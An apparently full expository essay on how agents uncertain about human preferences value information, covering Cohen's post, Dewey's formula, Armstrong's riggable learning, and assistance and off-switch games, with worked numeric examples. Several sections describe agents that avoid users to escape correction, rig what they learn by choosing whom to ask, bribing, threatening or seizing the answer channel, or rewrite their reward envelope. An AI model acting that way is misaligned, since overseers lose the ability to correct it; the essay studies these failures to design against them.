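Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, put the point in terms of information in a short forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. (The forum dates the post to March 2023, but it probably comes from 2019, since its comments appear to be that old and *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* mentions it.) Cohen argued that if an agent doesn't expect any future observation to change its beliefs, it will act on the weighted average of the utility functions it considers plausible, no matter how uncertain it is. He was responding to the common intuition that an agent unsure of its utility function will act conservatively until it knows more. He suggested that people who feel that uncertainty is central to a safety proposal should think instead about expected information gain, which he defined as how far the agent expects its future probabilities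 to differ from its present ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn. He said he talked about uncertainty because the change in the code is to replace a single reward function with a distribution over reward functions. A programmer can make that change and get exactly the same behaviour as before, which may be part of why the distinction is easy to miss.

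Cohen's correction is right, but information is still worth nothing if it can't change the agent's choice. Two questions with the same expected information gain can therefore differ greatly in value. Suppose the paperclip robot can get a truthful answer to one question about θ before it starts work. It could ask whether the person prefers paperclips to staples, which reveals whether θ is above 1/2. Or it could ask whether the person has a strong preference either way, which reveals whether θ is outside the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Each answer rules out half of the possible values, so each question has an expected information gain of one bit.

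The question about strength of preference doesn't help the robot, because the mean θ stays at 1/2 and the robot makes 50 of each item whatever the answer. Learning which item the person prefers moves the mean to 1/4 or 3/4, so the robot makes 90 of that item and expects a reward of 67.5. That one bit of information raises its expected reward by 17.5, nearly all of the 17.8 it could gain from knowing θ exactly.

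### What breaks the result

Stuart Russell, one of the authors of the 2016 paper, had a slide on this in a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*. It noted that AI researchers had largely ignored uncertainty about objectives, even though other kinds of uncertainty had been central to the field since the early 1980s. Russell gave a reason for this: such uncertainty is irrelevant in standard decision problems unless the environment provides further information about the objective, such as human actions or reward signals. The mean-reward theorem makes the exact conditions clear:

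- No evidence about θ reaches the agent while it still has choices to make.
- The world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever θ is.
- The agent ranks policies by their expected reward.

The most familiar exception to the theorem is an agent that observes its rewards. Suppose the paperclip robot makes two batches and sees its score after the first. Making 50 of each scores 50 for every value of θ, so the robot learns nothing about θ. Making 90 staples scores 90(1 − θ), from which the robot can work out θ exactly. It expects 45 from the batch of staples and 67.8 from the next batch, or 112.8 in total, compared with 100 for making 50 of each twice. So the robot has a reason to learn what the person wants, and it should do so by making 90 staples first and observing the score, even though it expects a lower score on that batch.

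A robot that planned both batches for the mean reward would miss this. It would make 50 of each twice and never see an informative score. The algebra fails because, when a robot uses the first score to choose its second batch, that batch depends on the score and therefore on θ. The states the robot visits are no longer independent of the reward function.

A robot can also learn about θ from the state of the world. If the person uses up staples faster than paperclips, a robot that can see the shelves can infer something about θ before it makes another batch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions. In their game, the robot can learn about θ only from what the human does, and the human no longer acts in the deployment phase.

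If the world depends on θ, averaging the rewards can go wrong even for a robot that observes nothing. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A person who wants staples keeps the staple machine loaded with wire, and a person who wants paperclips leaves it empty. A robot that switches on the machine gets 90 staples when they are worth 1 each and none when they are worthless, so its expected score is 45. A robot that averages the rewards separately from the output would expect 45 staples worth half a point each, for a total of 22.5. It might then reject the machine in favour of something worse, because its calculation ignores the fact that the machine makes staples exactly when the person wants them.

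The theorem also fails for a risk-averse agent, because the spread of possible rewards affects its choices. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. In one experiment, the designer has only grass, dirt and a target in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. Any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the designer's original environment, so the robot remains unsure how bad lava is. The paper points out that maximizing expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", so its robot plans for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions and avoids the lava.

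Unlike maximizing expected reward, planning for the worst case gives results that depend on the baseline from which the robot measures reward. Suppose the paperclip robot has to choose between making 90 staples and making 50 each of paperclips and staples. If the baseline is 50 of each, that option always scores 0 and the 90 staples could score as low as -50, so a worst-case planner makes 50 of each. If the baseline is 90 staples, the staples always score 0 and 50 of each could score as low as -40, so it makes the staples. An expected-reward maximizer prefers 50 of each by 5 with either baseline. *Inverse Reward Design* compares several baselines, including the robot's initial state and the average features of the training environment. The training average worked best in the paper's tests, though the right choice probably depends on the situation.

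*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) balances a policy's expected reward against its conditional value at risk, which is its average reward in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. The designer chooses how much weight to give each. A vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can be less cautious than a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road. Suppose the paperclip robot could make only 44 of each item instead of 50. The mean-reward robot would switch to making 90 of a single item, because its expected reward would be 45, but its average reward in the worst tenth of cases would be only 4.5. A robot that gave those cases much weight would still make 44 of each.

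None of this gives the robot a reason to ask. A cautious robot with no source of evidence will stay cautious indefinitely, and it can miss good outcomes as a result. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggests asking the designer follow-up questions as a way forward.

The agent does have a reason to learn what people want if it can get information from them. If the paperclip robot expects a truthful answer about which item the person prefers, it should be willing to give up to 17.5 in reward for that answer.

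### Waiting for an answer without asking for one

An agent can expect to learn what people want and still have no reason to ask them, because the information will arrive regardless of what the agent does. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this situation a delayed specification game. At some point the human tells the agent the complete true reward function, and the agent has no other way to learn about it. The timing may be random, but it doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Afterwards the agent follows the best policy for that reward function, so the only open question is how it should act until it is told.

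Turner and colleagues prove that the value of the agent's behaviour has two parts. The first is the mean reward it collects before the announcement. The second is the reward it could earn afterwards from wherever it has ended up, averaged over all the reward functions that might be announced. They compare the agent to an Uber driver between passengers, who parks where it will be easy to pick up a range of likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders. If the announcement is postponed indefinitely, the second part disappears and only the mean reward remains.

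Suppose the person will tell the paperclip robot θ at noon. If the robot starts work in the morning, it makes 50 of each and scores 50. If it waits until noon, it will know what to make but have time for only 90% of its normal output, so it expects to score 0.9 × 67.8, or about 61. It therefore waits, and would do so for any delay that reduced its output by less than about 26%.

Now suppose that the announcement might not come. If the robot waits and hears nothing, it will have to make 45 of each. Waiting then has an expected score of 45 + 16r, where r is the probability of an announcement, so the robot waits only if r is more than about 31%. If r is lower, it goes ahead in the morning, as the mean-reward theorem implies.

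The calculation is particularly simple when there is a constant probability p of an announcement at each step. Turner and colleagues show that the agent can then treat each state s as having a single known reward,

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*(s)],

where V*(s) is the most the agent could earn from s if it knew the true reward function, and E averages this over the candidates. It also discounts the future more heavily, multiplying its usual discount factor by 1 − p. So even here the uncertainty reduces to one reward function that an ordinary planner can handle. This reward function is different from the plain average because it gives credit for keeping options open.

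The paper addresses side effects, such as a robot breaking furniture because its instructions mention only crossing the room. Several proposed remedies penalize an agent for losing the ability to pursue other goals. Delayed specification games give a reason for such penalties, because an agent that expects to learn the true goal later has reason to leave the furniture intact in case somebody wants it.

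This sort of agent would not give up any reward to ask a question, since the person will announce θ at the same time whether or not it asks. An observer could still easily think it was trying to find out what people want, because it holds back, avoids irreversible steps, and changes course as soon as somebody tells it what to do. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that values its own abilities too highly might prevent people from correcting it, or wander so far away that they can't easily reach it. Neither can happen in their model, because the time of the announcement doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

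In a real workshop, that assumption would often be false. Suppose the paperclip robot could send the person a message in the morning and get an answer at ten o'clock instead of noon, losing 5% of its output instead of 10%. The message would be worth 0.05 × 67.8, or about 3.4, so the robot would have a reason to send it.

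## Agents that judge the future by today's estimate

The paperclip robot sends its message because it can work out how much better it would do with the answer. Many learning agents don't plan this way. Arbital describes a simple design that finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, takes the action that maximizes it, and fits a new reward function when more evidence comes in. A variant maximizes a weighted sum of several reward functions. Both versions work well enough if the user finishes demonstrating before the robot starts to act, but they run into trouble when the robot learns and acts over the same period, as it must to ask questions.

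If a robot of this kind can predict its own refitting, it can predict that it may soon pursue a different reward function, and that the result may score badly under its current one. It then has a reason to prevent the refitting, most easily by staying away from the user.

### Three robots and one correction

Arbital's 60/40 example is enough to work out how large a detour the parcel robot would accept, though Arbital doesn't do the calculation. Imagine three robots that give "home" a probability of 60% and would obey the user. Each can pass the restaurant, where the user will correct it if necessary, or avoid the restaurant and deliver to the house. All three expect that if they pass the restaurant, they will deliver to the house with probability 0.6 and to the office with probability 0.4. They differ only in how they score those deliveries.

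One robot scores each delivery by what it will believe at the time of that delivery. As in the earlier calculation, it values passing the restaurant at 1 and avoiding the restaurant at 0.6.

Another agent uses today's mean reward, which is 0.6 for the house and 0.4 for the office. It values passing the restaurant at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and avoiding it at 0.6.

The last robot uses only the reward function that is most likely today, which gives 1 to the house and 0 to the office. It values passing the restaurant at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and avoiding it at 1.

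| How the robot scores a delivery | Passing the restaurant | Avoiding it | Value of being corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its beliefs at the time of delivery | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| By today's mean reward | 0.52 | 0.6 | −0.08 |
| By today's likeliest reward function | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

The mean-reward robot would therefore give up as much as 0.08 in reward to avoid the user, and the likeliest-reward robot as much as 0.4. Neither is mistaken about what the user might say or how it would itself respond. The likeliest-reward robot would take a detour that lowers its reward by 0.3, because it expects 0.7 with the detour and 0.6 without it. By the first robot's calculation, that detour gives an expected reward of 0.3, when 1 was available.

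Information about θ never has positive value for the mean-reward robot. The house is the best destination by today's mean, so a plan that sometimes ends at the office can't score higher. If p is the probability of the likelier destination, passing the restaurant scores (2p − 1)(1 − p) less than avoiding it. This difference is zero at even odds, which is why the sandwich drone in *Value learners & wireheading* had no reason either to find out where its customer was or to avoid finding out. The difference is largest, at 0.125, when p is 75%.

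The likeliest-reward robot would give up as much as 1 − p in reward to avoid the user, the same amount the first robot would give up to hear from them. It would therefore sacrifice more reward the less certain it is about what the user wants. At 51/49, it would give up almost half of the reward it could earn.

Two possible fixes don't help much. Designers could make the robot ignore what the user says, but it would then drive to the house even if the user protested, and it would again have a reason to avoid a user who might switch it off. Or they could build the robot so that it doesn't foresee its own refitting. This robot passes the restaurant if that is the shortest route, but it won't make a detour to do so. Arbital adds that in other settings it can go round in circles forever, which could happen if the road to each destination kept giving it evidence for the other.

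*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of the same mistake, based on an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should bake cakes and a 50% chance that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. By its current estimate, each cake or death is worth 0.5. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half, for an expected score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scored each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer, it would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, so it would ask.

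Armstrong traces the error to a small change in notation. The probability that a utility function is correct should depend on the whole world that results from an action, including any answer the agent receives there. A common shortcut makes that probability depend only on the action and the evidence so far, so the calculation ignores the answer. Armstrong warns that this mistake is easy to make without noticing.

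### Scoring each future by its own evidence

According to Arbital, designers need at least one of two remedies. The first is to give the robot the fixed but indirect goal of doing well according to whichever reward function all the evidence ends up supporting. The user's remarks then change the robot's beliefs but not its goal.

Dewey's formula for choosing actions does this. Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the robot does and observes from beginning to end. The score of a policy π is

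V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The inner sum scores a history using the probabilities the robot would hold at the end of it, and the outer sum averages these scores over the histories the policy might produce. The mean-reward robot uses the same formula but replaces P(R | h) with P(R | now), which changes the result of meeting the user from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.08.

The evidence in h must include observations the robot has not yet made, because with only past observations the formula describes the faulty robot again. When h includes future observations, the robot treats "where does the user want the parcel?" the same way as "is the road closed?", and Good's theorem applies to both. Assistance games are one way to build such a robot.

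Arbital describes this remedy as the more intuitive of the two, and fairly easy to implement in simple domains. In general, though, a robot can't compute the posterior over everything a person might want. The remedy also commits designers to a Bayesian framework, which raises awkward questions about how to weigh different sets of preferences against each other. For instance, if the "office" candidate gave 10 for a correct delivery instead of 1, a robot that couldn't ask would go to the office, since 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 1. The robot might never learn which scale was right by watching the user choose between destinations, because a user who wants the office chooses it on either scale.

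Approximating the formula can bring back the original defect. *Value learners & wireheading*, which Charlie Steiner posted in 2016, considers an agent that looks only N steps ahead. The agent would do better over those N steps if its next self looked N − 1 steps ahead, the one after that N − 2, and so on, because all its later selves would then work towards the same end point. So it has a reason to make itself more short-sighted. A reply beneath the essay compares the agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. In two years the hedonist will care about the repayment and spend the third year worrying, so the best plan for the next three years includes some way of preventing the worry. Steiner's general point is that a change in the approximation looks like a harmful change in values to the agent using it. The parcel robot that avoids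 the restaurant is in the same position.

### Preferences about process

Arbital's other remedy is for the robot to learn what people think of its methods. If asked whether the robot should avoid them to prevent them from correcting it, users would say no. The robot can learn this preference the same way it learns where people like their parcels delivered, and then treat avoiding the user as bad.

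The robot would then not be learning human values in the usual sense, since the user doesn't care deeply which streets it takes. Arbital says that what the robot learns plays the role of robust instructions. Two kinds of agent already work this way: an approval-directed agent, which does what its user would approve of, and an agent that imitates what its user would do. Either may still ask a question to get a useful answer, but only because the user would see that the answer was useful.

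Suppose the robot learns that the user places a value k on being consulted, and adds k to its score for passing the restaurant. The mean-reward robot will stop avoiding the user if k is more than 0.08, and the likeliest-reward robot will if k is more than 0.4. For either robot to go out of its way to consult the user, k must also offset the penalty for the trip. A robot that plans with its future beliefs would accept any trip with a penalty below 0.4. To do the same, the mean-reward robot would need a k of 0.48 and the likeliest-reward robot would need 0.8. When the road to the office is closed, the user has nothing useful to tell the robot, so it should not make a trip to ask.

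A single learned preference for being consulted can't fit all these cases. The robot can easily predict that the user would disapprove of it hiding from them. It is much harder to predict how much trouble a particular question is worth, and the robot has to get this from the user's judgement instead of calculating it itself. So the remedy is probably better at stopping a robot from avoiding people than at making it ask the right number of questions.

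Arbital acknowledges that this approach is more ad hoc and less principled than Dewey's. But it suits agents that can only approximate Bayesian inference because their memory and computing power are limited, as they would be in any agent someone could build. Arbital also says its author became much more optimistic about controlling AI after starting to take the approach seriously.

### When the agent can choose what it learns

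Dewey's formula allows any rule for assigning probabilities to reward functions after each history, including a bad one. *Value learners & wireheading* reports Dewey's observation that an agent with well-behaved probabilities can't deliberately raise the probability of a particular utility function. This follows from Bayes' rule, since the average of the possible posteriors always equals the prior. But suppose a parcel robot's program treats the first answer it receives as settling θ. If the user's flatmate always answers "home", and the house is easier to reach than the office, the robot has a reason to ask the flatmate.

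Armstrong's second version of the cake example has this flaw. The agent now scores each future by the values it would hold in that future, as Dewey recommends. It has also worked out that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking therefore leads to one cake, which it will by then value at 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still be evenly split between cake and death, so it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. So it again doesn't ask. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to make sure it got the answer.

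This agent isn't a proper Bayesian, because its rule changes the probabilities only when somebody speaks. If it knows that a trustworthy answer will be "cake", it should already believe that cake is right. Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now.

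The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one item and one of the other, and will find out which is the easy one before it starts. It plans to make the easy one and expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source is about to announce that the morally right item is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will make one of that item and score only 1, so it has a reason not to listen. Yet the probabilities it gives to cake and death being right stay at 50/50 on average whether or not it listens. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". An agent that meets the stronger condition and scores futures by the values it will have then doesn't avoid information about values that it can get without giving anything up, and it seeks such information only to make better decisions.

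Armstrong lists several ways an agent that fails these conditions could bias the answer in its favor: choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using leading questions or ambiguous wording, bribing or threatening people, and taking over the communication channel to supply its own answers. Some of these would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary effort to learn what people want.

Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and offered a cruder design as well. When the agent switches from utility function u to utility function v, its score becomes

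v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it doesn't switch).

The agent loses what it expects to earn under v and gains what it would have earned under u, so the switch makes no difference to its expected score. For the mean-reward parcel robot, this raises the value of passing the restaurant from 0.52 to 0.6, the same as avoiding it. The robot will no longer give up reward to avoid the user, but it won't give up any to meet them either. Armstrong acknowledges that designers would have to add any desire to learn separately, and that doing so would upset the balance. The agent would also sacrifice anything it might value after the switch for a tiny gain before it.

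### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turn these ideas into general definitions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They use a scoring rule of the same form as Dewey's, and define a learning process as any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the agent learns about it by learning about the world. Let μ stand for a possible environment. There must be probabilities P(R | μ), which don't depend on what the agent does, such that

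P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions affect which evidence it sees, but not what the evidence is about.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the average result of learning, and riggable otherwise. Each complete history h leaves the agent with a mean reward function, Σ_R P(R | h) R. In an unriggable process, from any point the agent could reach, every policy it could follow gives the same average of these functions over possible histories.

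Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking yields a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, and medicine yields only 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. The same rule can fall into any of three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

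- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, it is unriggable, because each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But the child can still influence it. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, so it isn't a fact about that world.
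- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whatever the goal. The child knows what each parent will say:

| | Reward if the goal is banker | Reward if the goal is doctor | Goal after asking | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
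| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor, but the child asks her anyway, because 9 is more than 1. The child gives up reward and learns nothing from the conversation, since the child already knew both answers. An onlooker could easily think the child takes the mother's advice seriously.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. They also prove that any riggable process would lead the agent to make such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions. A riggable process that causes no trouble with one set of rewards can therefore lead to bad choices with another.

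Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of possible environments, that gives the same mean reward function after every history, so an agent would behave the same way under both. But the construction can get the right averages from reward functions that are implausible as descriptions of the true goal. For the child who thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, it sets the true goal at one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker", and at an equal mixture of the two rewards when they would disagree.

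So an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and plays to lose.

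### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with simulated agents on a small grid. The father stands one square from the start, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money and a stethoscope are each next to the start, in different directions. The money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each career a probability of one half. The agents learned by trial and error, in 1,000 runs for each setup.

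When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker reward, but without the mother's answer the agent would have given "banker" a probability of only one half. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither and went for the money, which scored −0.1 under the doctor reward. It did so because it expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 if it stayed undecided, compared with 0.7 if it asked the father and fetched the stethoscope.

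The second result shows that Dewey's formula alone does not always make agents want to learn. This agent plans for its future beliefs but still avoids a question it could ask with almost no loss. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the agent's probabilities record whether a conversation has taken place and aren't real beliefs about a fixed fact.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to define the right reward function by what the agent would have learned if it had followed some default policy. They compare three instructions to a newly built agent. The first is to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, which is safe. The second is to maximize the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, which lets the agent write its own. The third is to maximize the one that would have been there an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent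 on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been inside.

On the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career became whatever she would say. An agent that already knew her answer no longer went to check it, and no longer stayed undecided to avoid it. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the original agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Since the father is wrong half the time by the mother's standard, its true average was 2.45. The corrected agent walked farther to ask the mother and averaged 5.0. Going straight for the money without asking would have averaged 4.9, so the agent had a small reason to ask, because the answer added 0.5 to the average and the extra walking subtracted 0.4.

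*Value learners & wireheading* suggests something similar for an agent that learns from people's corrections. The agent would predict those corrections with a model that leaves out its own influence on people. The essay's test for a bad design is whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a button that rewrites human brains. With the restricted model it wouldn't, because the model doesn't connect the button to the corrections. The agent would still want to learn, for example by playing practice rounds that don't count towards its score. Steiner admits that there is something odd about planning with a model the agent could know to be false.

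Both versions require designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers can't count on fixing it later. Even the instruction to do what a parent would say needs definitions of "parent" and "asking", and an agent that gains from a loose definition will have a reason to exploit it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a discussion of agents that are part of the world they reason about, also calls it difficult to specify a learning process for Dewey's agents that doesn't cause other problems.

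## How assistance games make asking worthwhile

An assistance game treats θ as a fact about the person that is already true before the robot acts. If the robot also has a sound model of how people with different values of θ behave, its learning process is uninfluenceable, and Good's theorem applies to questions about what the person wants.

### The game and its reduction to one planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game from a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes, a set Θ of possible values of θ, the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a starting distribution and a discount factor γ. The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the starting distribution, which both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Both earn the same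 reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it can't use the reward to learn about θ.

The robot's goal is always to maximize reward for the human, not to adopt the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches somebody in the morning may infer that the person wants coffee, but it would be a mistake for the robot to start wanting coffee for itself.

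Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard, because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the human knows only one thing the robot doesn't, which is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players can see. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take and gives the human a rule with an action for each value of θ, such as "say 'home' if you want the parcel at home, and 'office' if you want it at the office". It then uses the human's action to update its probabilities for θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same reward.

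As a result, there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities over θ. If two histories lead to the same state and the same probabilities, the rest of the problem is identical, so the robot doesn't need a record of earlier steps.

But the coordinator is a mathematical device, and nobody can program the human half of its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding the best pair of policies doesn't fully solve the game, because a real person and robot would still have to arrive at matching policies separately.

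The reduction is simpler if the human's policy is known and fixed. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that finding the robot's best response then means solving an ordinary POMDP, with the human as part of the robot's environment. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives the example of a robot helping someone cook either a sandwich or tomato soup. If the person chooses ingredients based only on the recipe they want and what is already on the counter, without considering the robot, the robot can treat the recipe like any other hidden fact about its environment.

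### Where information gets its value

Let b stand for the robot's probabilities over θ, and let π(aᴴ | s, θ) be the probability that a person with preference parameter θ takes action aᴴ in state s. The most the robot can expect from state s is

V(s, b) = max over aᴿ of [ r(s, b, aᴿ) + γ Σ P(aᴴ, s′ | s, b, aᴿ) V(s′, b′) ].

The first term, r(s, b, aᴿ), is the immediate reward averaged over θ and over what the human might do. The sum runs over the human's possible actions aᴴ and the possible next states s′. After seeing aᴴ, the robot updates its probabilities for θ to b′, which are proportional to b(θ) π(aᴴ | s, θ).

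Information has value because the last term uses b′, so the robot plans on choosing its later actions with better knowledge. If we replace b′ with b, the robot plans as though it will never learn anything, like the frozen robots that maximize the mean reward.

For the parcel robot, the spot outside the restaurant is worth 1 with b′ in the equation and 0.6 with b. The difference of 0.4 is the value of a perfect answer, which here is part of the value of a location. Valuing the answer isn't enough to get it from the user, but the robot can move to a state in which the user's next action will be informative.

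The discount factor determines how long a detour the robot should take to hear the answer. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the direct route to the house is worth 0.6. A detour of n extra steps discounts the reward of 1 to 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.66 for four steps and 0.59 for five. The robot should therefore accept a detour of up to four steps.

Ramsey's curve illustrates why the last term can't make information harmful. Each fixed plan's expected reward is a straight line when plotted against the robot's probabilities, and V is the highest of these lines at each point.

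The equation contains no separate bonus for learning. If every θ gave the same rewards, the robot would have no use for b, however uncertain it was about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where researchers make efficient learning the objective. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, likewise describes learning as "an instrumentally useful behavior" for a robot that must maximize a reward only the human knows. Shah's robot learns from how people have left a room before it arrives. A vase still standing in a busy corridor suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over, and the robot can use this as a starting point before it interacts with anyone.

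### Deferring to a person who knows

The simplest assistance game in which asking is worthwhile involves a single proposal. It comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers who introduced the original assistance game. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell classed it as an assistance game, along with inverse reward design. A robot is considering an action that would give the human an unknown utility u. It can act, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. An informed and rational human allows the action if u is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off.

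Acting is worth E[u] to the robot, where E is the average over the robot's probabilities for u. Switching itself off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is always at least as large as both u and 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Neth illustrates this with an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the booking, Alice accepts with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so proposing has an expected utility of 18. In a second version, the range is −10 to 90, and Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. The expected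 utility is then 40 for booking without asking and 40.5 for proposing.

When the action looks good on average, the advantage of deferring is the probability that the action would be a mistake times the average size of the mistake. This is 0.4 × 20 = 8 in the first version and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the second. In the second version, Rob would therefore book without asking if the question left Alice worse off by even 1 in time and annoyance.

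Alice's decision takes effect directly, unlike the answer the parcel robot gets from the user outside the restaurant, so Rob never has to work out what her answer implies about her other preferences. But the result depends on Alice knowing u and acting on it, and on Rob being right to trust her to do so.

### Learning and acting in the same policy

Many systems for learning rewards have two stages. A program first collects comparisons or demonstrations and fits a reward function to them, and then a planner maximizes that function. Shah and colleagues call this reward learning. They show that it amounts to a restricted assistance game, in which the human and robot only communicate in the first stage and the robot acts alone in the second.

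An assistant without these restrictions can still choose to ask all its questions first and then work alone, as a reward learner does, so its best policy can't be worse than a reward learner's. Shah and colleagues show in small simulated kitchens that it can also do many things a reward learner can't.

Suppose a robot has to bake Alice a pie but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, which are equally likely. Alice is busy for the next ten minutes, and the dough takes ten minutes to make. In an assistance game, the robot can act before it finishes learning, so it makes the dough, which every pie needs, and then asks Alice about the filling. It is sure to make the right pie and loses no time. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can either wait for Alice and serve the pie ten minutes later, or guess the filling now with a one in three chance of being right.

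In another kitchen example, the robot knows that Alice wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it doesn't know whether she would mind worms in her compost. A reward learner has to decide in advance whether to ask her, while an assistant can wait and ask only if it finds a worm.

This difference grows with the number of things that might go wrong. Suppose there are twenty such questions, each with a 5% chance of becoming relevant, and asking one reduces reward by 0.01. Asking all of them beforehand reduces reward by 0.2, while asking each one only if it becomes relevant reduces it by 0.01 on average. An assistant that values information correctly may therefore ask far fewer questions than a system designed to reduce its uncertainty about θ.

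The assistant can also learn from what Alice does for her own purposes. If she takes cherries out of the refrigerator, that is evidence about which pie she wants, even though the assistant didn't ask. A reward learner that accepts only answers to its queries would miss this evidence.

### Why the person has a reason to teach

The human receives the same reward as the robot, and gets more of it if the robot understands θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a major difference from earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues, who also studied assistants that can't observe the goal but modelled the human as part of the environment.

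In the office-supplies game, the human acts first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes its own much larger batch. Most research on learning from demonstrations assumes that the human acts like an expert working alone. Such an expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if θ is above 1/2, and one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2.

A person who knows that the robot is watching should instead make one of each item when θ is close to 1/2. Suppose the robot responds to two of one item by making 90 of it, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Making two staples is then worth 2(1 − θ) now and 90(1 − θ) later, for a total of 92(1 − θ). Making one of each is worth 1 now and 50 later, for a total of 51, whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two of the other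 item is better than one of each when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554.

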